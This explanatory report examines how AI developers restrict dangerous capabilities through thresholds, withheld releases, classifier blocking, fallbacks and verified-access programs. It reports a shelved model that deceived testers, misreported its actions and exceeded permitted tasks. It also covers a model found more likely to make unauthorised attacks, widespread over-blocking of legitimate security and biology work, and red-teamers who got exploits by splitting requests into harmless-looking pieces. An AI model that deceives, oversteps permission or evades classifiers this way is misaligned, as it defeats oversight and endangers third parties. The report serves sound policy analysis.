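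### Fixed thresholds

The leading developers' written policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. The developer decides in advance which safeguards a model will need if it can do a particular dangerous thing, so nobody has to estimate V, p or H.

One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The policy recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams have not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "High" and a "Critical" level in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 version)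 sets "critical capability levels". The company has to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level before the general release of a model that reaches one.

Thresholds have an advantage over the rule because a developer can set them before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it has less reason to skew the answer. Outsiders can also check whether a company kept a promise more easily than whether it estimated p honestly. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still firmly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

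Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues in its current policy that if one careful developer pauses while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. The policy now separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and each risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This combines thresholds with cost-benefit reasoning, and makes it less certain what Anthropic will do when a model crosses a threshold.

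Both companies also make some commitments conditional on what their rivals do. Under its framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a model above its highest threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. These clauses make sense in terms of p, which is highest when attackers have no other model to use, but they also allow each company to lower its standards because another one did.

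In practice, developers revise thresholds as models approach them. In February, a model met Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts to develop weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, the model had to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, but potential damage comparable to that of COVID-19 was enough. Anthropic made the change in May and says the new version better matches the threat that concerned it. Mowshowitz accepts that a company may sometimes have good evidence for relaxing a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to cross the threshold. That is sensible, because a threshold loses its main advantage if it moves whenever a model reaches it.

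Tests can also become outdated. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests no longer capture increases in its models' capabilities. The company was therefore less confident in its assessment of a new internal model than it had been in earlier reports. Much of OpenAI's policy dates from 2023, and the company now considers that original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

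OpenAI's experience also shows the limits of a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. OpenAI strengthened its security and later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Crossing the threshold led to more safeguards and some delay, but the company still had to decide how many legitimate security requests to block, and a threshold doesn't help with that decision because it includes no estimate of what users lose.

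The rule does help with it, and also helps a developer decide when to lift a restriction, for instance after an equally capable open-weight model has reduced p. Its weakness is that nobody knows the necessary numbers well, and the company supplying them has an interest in the result. A developer can use a threshold to decide when a model needs strong safeguards and how much risk may remain, and then use the rule to choose the least burdensome restriction that meets that standard.

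### Holding a model back before release

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, did not always report its actions accurately, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

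OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described the decision as a trade-off. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But a persistent agent may also carry on when it should stop and ask for permission. Greater persistence could therefore increase both V and the expected harm.

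Shelving the model was cheaper for users than withdrawing it after release would have been. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and nobody outside OpenAI had built a product on the new version, so they lost only the improvement it would have brought. If that improvement is worth $50 million a week and the problem takes six weeks to fix, holding the model back costs users $300 million. If the company instead releases the model and then withdraws it for six weeks, users lose the same $300 million and must also move their products to another model and back. At $60 million for each move, the total is $420 million, before counting any days when those products do not work.

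The difference grows as more products come to rely on the model. Holding a model back also prevents more harm than withdrawing it, because a withdrawal cannot undo misuse that has already occurred. Some risk remains even if the model is held back because, as OpenAI points out, a model with advanced hacking skills can also do harm during internal development through its own unauthorised actions.

With GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike in the earlier example, the main concern was the model's own conduct. Here the developer can replace p × H with the number of harmful actions a week multiplied by their average cost. If agents perform 500 million tasks a week, and one in 100,000 leads to an unauthorised action that does $2,000 of damage, the total is $10 million a week. This equals the expected harm from the rare $100 billion catastrophe but is much easier to estimate from tests and user reports.

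The risk from the shelved model should be compared with the risk from GPT-6 Astra, the model that customers keep using. According to Mint, AISI found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Shelving Astra's successor reduced harm only to the extent that the successor would have done more harm than Astra.

Holding a model back can still be a mistake. Customers waited only weeks in this case, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A longer delay could harm customers more than a brief withdrawal. The loss is also easy to overlook, because people rarely complain about not having a model they have never used. A developer should estimate V for an unreleased model too, for example from a trial with a small group of customers.

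## Blocking dangerous requests with classifiers

Instead of withholding a model, a developer can release it and block only the requests that look dangerous. Most of the people it blocks will be harmless, because attackers send a tiny share of all requests. The number of people blocked depends on where the developer sets the boundary, which Anthropic moved four times for its Fable models between June and November 2026.

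### How the screening works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes two stages of screening for cybersecurity. A *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers inside the main model as it processes text, checks all traffic and flags anything that seems to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads the flagged conversations, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block. The probe needs little extra computation because it uses numbers the main model has already computed, and the second language model only has to run on a small part of the traffic.

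To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and added attacks produced by its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible. For biology, Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from blocked content, then produces training examples from those rules.

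### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one blocked request in 1,000 would be harmful. For at least half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless request in 100,000.

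A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. A mild response, such as answering with an older model, is much more appropriate than closing the account.

Screening in two stages can reduce the number of mistakes. If the probe sends 5% of harmless requests to the language model, and the language model wrongly flags 2% of those, the system blocks about 10,000 harmless requests instead of 100,000. It still catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones if each stage catches 99.5% of the harmful requests it screens. The 2% may be optimistic, because the language model only screens requests that already look suspicious.

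Attackers can also try again, so a classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests may still let a persistent attacker through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that recognises a request will often recognise a reworded version too. Repeated flags on one account are also much stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag.

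### The cost of a safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which it blocks. Lowering that score widens the safety margin. These invented figures show the effect for the same 10 million requests:

| Margin | Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90 | 10,000 |
| Medium | 95 | 30,000 |
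| Wide | 99 | 100,000 |

The wide margin blocks four more harmful requests a day than the medium one, but also 70,000 more harmless ones. If each wrongly blocked request costs its user 50 cents in lost time or quality, the wider margin costs $35,000 a day. That is worthwhile if the extra harmful requests it blocks would each have added more than $8,750 of expected harm on average. This is easy to believe of requests for help with a biological weapon but doubtful for small-scale fraud, so a developer should set a different margin for each subject.

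The margin also limits what a user can get from a narrow jailbreak. For this reason, in June 2026 Anthropic considered all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to then, including Amazon's, to be minor.

### Where Anthropic drew the line in cybersecurity

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It has four categories:

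| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until the company has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
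| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to an attack, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or bypassing CAPTCHAs, though other classifiers may block some of these.

The prohibited category covers skills that help attackers far more than defenders, but it also includes some ordinary defensive work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and moving data out of a network. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block that use. This excludes intended blocks on professionals who attack a client's network with permission, so more legitimate users are turned away than Anthropic's false positive figures show.

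The distinction between flaws that other models can find and flaws they cannot was also hard to apply. A request to check code looks the same whether the code contains an obvious flaw or a very obscure one, and nobody knows which until they have checked. A classifier could assess the model's answer instead of the request, but it would need information on which flaws every rival model can find.

Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in *source code*, the text that programmers write, but not in *compiled binaries*, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. This distinction is easier to detect. Attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source code of their own products. The compromise is reasonable, but it can still help attackers and block defenders. Attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital that wants to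 check a program it has bought may have only the binary.

Dangerous and legitimate work are harder to separate in biology. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. An attacker can describe a dangerous project in the same terms. The company therefore blocks whole fields, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, for everyone without special access.

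### What a fallback changes for the user

At launch, the fallback to Opus 4.8 covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation. Anthropic argued that an answer from the older model is a far better experience than a refusal. For most people this is clearly right, since someone who asks about a cough loses little when a slightly older model answers.

A security team loses more. The classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic concluded that the model performs nearly identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. A team that does only this work gains almost nothing from the newer model, but it is no worse off than before the release if it keeps the older one.

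A fallback can also lower the quality of work outside the restricted subjects. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference between their scores should come mostly from the safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The loss across all work is probably smaller, because command-line work probably sets off the classifiers more often than most work does. The gap is still a better measure than the number of blocks, since it shows how much worse the results became.

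Users may misinterpret a switch to a fallback model even when the product notifies them. When Fable 5 returned in July, many thought Anthropic had made it less capable. According to paddo, an outside tester found that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model. The fallback model's defences also matter, because every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model.

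OpenAI had used the same method for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, sending flagged requests to GPT-5.2. A fault that month made the system flag too many requests. Programmers can't easily tell a fault like this from a deliberately wide safety margin, so an AI developer should promptly say which it is.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends Fable 5's frequent fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on the grounds that Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards. Users who got Opus 4.8 for 5% of their requests would otherwise have had it for all of them. This is a good answer to people who wished Anthropic had waited. It is a weaker defence of any particular safety margin after release, when the alternative is a more accurate classifier. Mowshowitz also wants Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

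### Fable's settings from June to November 2026

Anthropic's announcements give a rough history of how the boundary moved:

| Date | Change | Effect on legitimate users | Evidence on dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with wide margins | Safeguards fire in under 5% of sessions; almost all biology blocked | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty |
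| July 1 | New cyber classifier after the suspension | More blocks in routine coding and debugging | Blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" fires on harmful and dual-use research |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool | Top marks on a test of harmful requests; about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker |
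| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Company calls the safeguards as robust as before |

The launch figure counts sessions, and one session can include many requests. If a typical session had 20 requests and each had an independent 0.25% chance of setting off a classifier, about 5% of sessions would include a block. The same blocks would therefore seem much rarer if they were reported per request. The launch figure also includes any dangerous requests that the safeguards caught, but these are probably too rare to change it much.

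Users' experiences varied widely around the average. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the security magazine CSO that Fable 5 passed routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the older model. A list Anthropic published a few weeks later classes incident response as benign, so those blocks were mistakes by the company's own standard, even if it had accepted in advance that a wide margin would produce them.

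Anthropic says that in the few cases where the July classifier missed Amazon's technique, the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier made ordinary programming more annoying and probably achieved little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had found the same flaws. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to let the model return, but that political benefit is little help in deciding how wide the margin should be.

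The clearest improvement for ordinary users came in August, when Anthropic, advised by experts inside and outside the company, rewrote its biology classifier's rules to specify which harmless uses were exempt, then retrained it. People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret a laboratory result, explain symptoms or help with a biology course. Health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks, but the company said the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist may therefore have almost the same problem as before, even with 85% fewer fallbacks.

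In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same figure for Fable 5.1, 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August reduction counted again, because Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. SVA Consulting, which advises businesses, describes the figure more narrowly, as a reduction in interventions on harmless elementary questions.

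Anthropic still separates a public model with strong safeguards from a less restricted one for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Fable 5.2 reduced the number of blocks further. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing across three of the company's products. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

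Multiplying the reductions would put biology blocks at about 9% of their June level (0.15 × 0.6) and cyber blocks at about 16% of Fable 5's level (0.4 × 0.4). These figures are approximate because Anthropic measured the changes on different products, and the September figure for cybersecurity covers only Claude Code.

### Fewer blocks and missed requests

A classifier that blocks fewer harmless requests may have improved or may simply let more requests through, so readers also need to know how many harmful requests it misses.

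Part of the fall between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from a policy change. The newer model is allowed to look for flaws in source code, so it now accepts some requests that were correctly blocked before under the company's definition. The change may well be right, but it does not show that the classifier became better at telling attackers from defenders. A change in who uses the model could also lower the rate. Anthropic advises people whose security work cannot run on Fable to apply for special access to other models, and when these frequently blocked users switch, they no longer count toward the average.

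The system card includes evidence that accuracy improved. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers received the highest possible score.

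That last result is less informative than it appears. Once a classifier scores perfectly, the test can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse. Most attackers also disguise their requests. Anthropic's test of vulnerability finding has another weakness. The company chose the examples with probes that monitor its traffic, so the test will not reveal requests that both those probes and the blocking probes miss.

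Attack tests are more useful here because testers try to get past the boundary. In one internal test, Anthropic gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the protected model and a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker can see when the system blocks it, return to an earlier point, and try something else. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

Outside testers also had little success. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones.

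Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that each required reproducing an exploit for a publicly known flaw. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions they split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a repair, a test of the repair or an explanation of how a type of flaw works. They never told Fable 5.1 what the pieces were for. In four of those sessions they got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

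Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help, in which case the marginal risk is low. But it did not report a comparison. The flaws were also all publicly known, so the same method might be more useful to an attacker working on an unknown one. A tighter boundary would be a poor remedy because it would have to block repairs and explanations that defenders need every day. It is better to look for suspicious combinations of requests across conversations. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This takes some privacy away from business customers, including those who never send a dangerous request.

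Random checks of unblocked traffic will not reveal the miss rate either. In the example of 10 million requests, the one harmful request that the classifier misses is mixed in with about 9.9 million harmless ones, so reviewers who read 10,000 unblocked requests would almost certainly not find it. To measure the miss rate, a developer has to send known harmful requests through ordinary accounts and count how many get past. It should run the same set on each version of the classifier, add new attacks as testers discover them, and publish the result alongside the fall in false positives.

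The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, which is encouraging given how Fable 5.1's performed in September. A miss rate would be more convincing, particularly after the number of blocks fell by more than half.

### Hidden restrictions

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that users could not see. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, quoted in Willison (2026), that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that spread training over many computers. The company said it did this because AI models are increasingly able to speed up their own development, and noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models.

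Anyone could read about the restriction in the 319-page system card, but users received no notice when it made the help they got less effective. With the other safeguards, users learned that an older model had answered.

Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests. Companies that build AI models probably send much more than average, so the true share may be lower, though it would still be far above 0.03%.

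Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with its developer's own goals. After other researchers also protested, Anthropic dropped the policy and revised the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differ in nature from Fable 5's other safeguards. The restriction therefore remained, but users could now see it.

A hidden restriction does more damage per request than a visible one. A user who sees a notice can avoid most of the loss by switching to another model. Without a notice, users keep relying on poor answers throughout a project, and a researcher may abandon a good design because the model's weakened advice made it look bad. People outside the restricted group are affected too, since anyone who gets a bad answer about machine learning has reason to wonder whether it was deliberate. Users also cannot report false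 positives they do not know about, so the developer loses its best source of information about mistakes.

Visible blocks can help attackers, though, who can keep rewording a request until the notice disappears. In the apology that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that making the limits visible would cause more false positives. This is probably because limits that people can test need a wider safety margin. If so, Anthropic replaced a small number of serious, undetectable errors with a larger number of minor ones that users can see and work around. That seems better for legitimate users. It might be less clearly better when the danger is as severe as a biological weapon, but even then a developer can refuse openly without explaining what triggered the refusal.

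The restriction's purpose added to the problem, because users have more reason to insist that a restriction be visible when the developer benefits from it commercially. Blocking help with ransomware protects third parties, whereas limiting help with rival models also protects Anthropic's business, whatever its other motives.

### Signs of a badly set boundary

A developer can start by sorting a sample of blocked requests into its own published categories. If many of them fall under uses it means to allow, the margin is too wide or the classifier is inaccurate. The developer should do this separately for each profession or subject. At the launch of Fable 5, that would have revealed the problem Lee described.

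Developers can also judge whether a block is worthwhile by comparing the fallback model's answers with those the newer model would have given. If the fallback model handles the blocked requests about as well, legitimate users lose little, but so do attackers, and the block is hardly worth the inconvenience. This was probably true of the July classifier's blocks. If the fallback model does much worse, each block matters more to both groups, and the developer should spend its reviewers' time on these cases.

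A drop in performance on unrelated work, as on Terminal-Bench, suggests that the classifier is reacting to the style of a task. Rewording a request can reveal a similar fault. A classifier should treat a request to repair a flaw the same way whether or not it includes "exploit", one of the words associated with more refusals of the student defenders' requests.

It is harder to tell when a boundary is too loose, because attackers who get past it do not report it. Possible signs are that testers need less time or money to get past each new version, that reviewers of stored traffic find harmful projects no classifier flagged, or that flagged accounts keep sending slightly altered requests and then suddenly stop triggering the classifier. Those accounts may have given up, or they may have found a wording that works.

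## Giving verified users wider access

A classifier's only input is the text of a request, and a defender and an attacker may write identical requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives this as the reason the company began checking who its security users are. In a trusted access program, the developer also knows something about the sender, so it can relax its safeguards for only some people.

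### From application to monitoring

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the process in the most detail. Since October 6, 2026, the program has had three tiers. *Defense Access* is for work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming reported flaws. *Red Team Access* is for attacking systems with the owner's permission, including writing exploits. *Specialized Access* is for the same kind of work on critical systems, such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.2.

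Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A testing firm can show, for example, an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A company's own red team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

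Organisations must also attest to security measures, such as phishing-resistant logins and, for the upper two tiers, background checks on staff. Anthropic relies on the attestation alone for some measures and enforces others through software, for instance by denying access to a group of users whose API keys last too long.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand is currently delaying Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target time because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. After approval, an administrator has to turn on access for particular staff on most products. Mythos takes about five more business days to reach customers who buy through a cloud company. A security team that applies only once an attack has begun will probably get access too late, as Hugging Face would have in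 July. Teams that expect to need access are better off joining the program in advance.

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A hospital's security team with Red Team Access is still subject to the biology classifier, and Anthropic warns that even permitted security work will sometimes be blocked. Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it fails), election interference and physical damage.

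Anthropic normally stores members' data so that it can look for misuse, and people may review what the automated monitors flag. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. An organisation that exceeds its number of approved users in Anthropic's developer console also loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. At OpenAI, an individual member who turns off the required account security can lose approval, and must then verify their identity and apply again even if they turn the security back on.

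### The programs compared

OpenAI has renamed and restructured its program since February. It is now part of *Daybreak*, the company's set of security products, and has two tiers called Blue and Red. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began in April as a smaller arrangement for organisations whose software many others depend on. It started with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, plus more than 40 other organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 in early June. Glasswing's members are now moving to the Specialized tier.

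Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biology, and had enrolled the first participants by late August. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Program | Who can take part | What they get | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra | No figure given |
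| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Approved businesses; a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval | No figure given |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Builders and operators of critical software and infrastructure | Mythos Preview, then its successors | About 200 organisations in June |
| Cyber Verification Program, Defense (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work | No figure given |
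| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same models for authorised attacks | No figure given |
| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same models for tests of critical systems | No figure given |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.2 with safeguards meant for professional research | First participants enrolled by August; no total given |

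Without the numbers of applicants, approvals and refusals, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the programs restore most of the access that professionals lose because of the classifiers, or only a small part of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals differently. A freelance researcher with Defense Access can use Anthropic's strongest model with fewer blocks. In OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the same researcher gets fewer refusals only on less capable models, and uses OpenAI's best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI has said it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users.

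### Who is left out

Independent researchers normally cannot get access to the upper tiers at either company. They can use the models to analyse malware or confirm a reported flaw, but only organisations can use them for work that centres on developing exploits. This is a loss, since lone researchers find many flaws that companies miss. The restriction is understandable, though, because an organisation has a registration and a reputation to lose, and someone inside it can notice a colleague's misuse.

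A small testing company without an accreditation or similar credential can still apply for Red Team Access if it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent work for clients. Large competitors easily meet these conditions, but a skilled tester who set up a company last month fails the first and possibly the second.

Giving only some companies wider access can put their competitors at a disadvantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders have the best tools, in a field where talent, data and infrastructure used to matter most. Glasswing's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Rivals outside the program had to compete with them for months without the same model. Anthropic had a good reason to choose companies whose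 software protects many others, but its choice also benefited those companies financially.

Access also depends on the country a firm is in, which the firm cannot change. After the export order, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations, although Glasswing had expanded to more than fifteen countries in June. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* repeated the restriction for Mythos 5.1 and said that the company was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. In an October version of its program rules, Anthropic said it could refuse applicants because of their legal environment or the risk that somebody could compel them to hand over access. It also said it would be more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

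Biologists face a similar divide. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. The company's separate terms for trusted biology research cover only work that an institution has authorised. A scientist between jobs, or at a startup with no biosafety committee, would have trouble meeting either requirement.

The last group is companies that want to build the less restricted model into something they sell. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to extend their access to customers and sends such companies to a partner program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of intended partners. At Anthropic, a security firm can apply to use the model on a client's behalf if the firm's staff run it and the client receives only the finished work.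 A company can also apply to sell a defensive product in which customers neither direct the model nor see its raw answers. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) bases these rules on the view that the greatest danger comes from people who can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot then ask the model for an exploit. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. This lets many businesses get most of the defensive benefit without each employee being vetted. The safety of this arrangement depends heavily on how well Anthropic checks that customers own the code they scan, because a list of unrepaired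 flaws is useful to an attacker even without exploits.

### When vetting fails

Unauthorised users have gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. Vetting confirms that an organisation is what it claims to be, but not that every later request comes from the people the developer meant to give access to.

Giving verified users wider access can go wrong if their accounts are stolen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of its models involved credentials taken from business customers. The risk grows quickly with the size of a program. As an invented example, suppose 20 organisations have 25 approved users each, and each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is about 39%. With 200 organisations it is over 99%. The designer of any sizeable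 program should therefore assume that an account will be stolen and plan how to detect it.

This is why the companies ask for so much account security. Individual Daybreak members need a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. On December 15, Anthropic will stop letting Defense Access members use API keys, which work for anyone who obtains them.

Verification can also fail because the developer makes a mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and said the fault was its own error, but those members had to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval. It would be fairer to let members who had done nothing wrong keep limited access during the new check, unless there were signs that impostors had exploited the fault.

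### The GPT-5.6 preview

In the programs described so far, the developer mostly decides who gets access. But in June 2026, the US government helped choose the first customers for a family of models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on June 26 that, at the government's request, GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) put the number at about 20 and, citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved each customer. It called this the first release of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

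The government's formal powers had not changed. Under the voluntary scheme of early June, it asks for up to 30 days of early access, and The Next Web notes that the executive order behind the scheme explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But Anthropic had lost both its new models to an export order two weeks earlier, so a government request carried more weight than the text of the executive order suggests.

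OpenAI agreed to the preview but objected to it in the same announcement, arguing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while the company and the administration worked out a repeatable procedure. OpenAI has a commercial motive to object, since it loses sales when it can serve only 20 customers. But the objection is sound in this case because the preview held back the models for every purpose, when the concern was mainly about cybersecurity.

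The restriction also covered the cheaper models. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. A company that spent $20,000 a month on GPT-5.5 would have missed about $10,000 in savings for each month it waited for Terra. Terra would have given an attacker little that GPT-5.5 did not already provide.

The case for the preview is that OpenAI could not rule out harmful uses that its tests had missed. In those tests, Sol had not produced a complete working exploit for Chromium or Firefox, but it had found some of the building blocks, and OpenAI admitted that benchmarks cannot capture every way people will combine a model with other tools. Limiting access to known customers for a few weeks has little downside if testers use the time well. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its safeguards interfered with normal work, but twenty hand-picked partners are a poor sample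 for that because they are unlikely to include students, freelancers or small companies.

The restriction was temporary. By late November, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the models people can use with standard safeguards and no special approval. No one has settled who would choose the customers next time, or by what criteria.

### Identity checks and stored data

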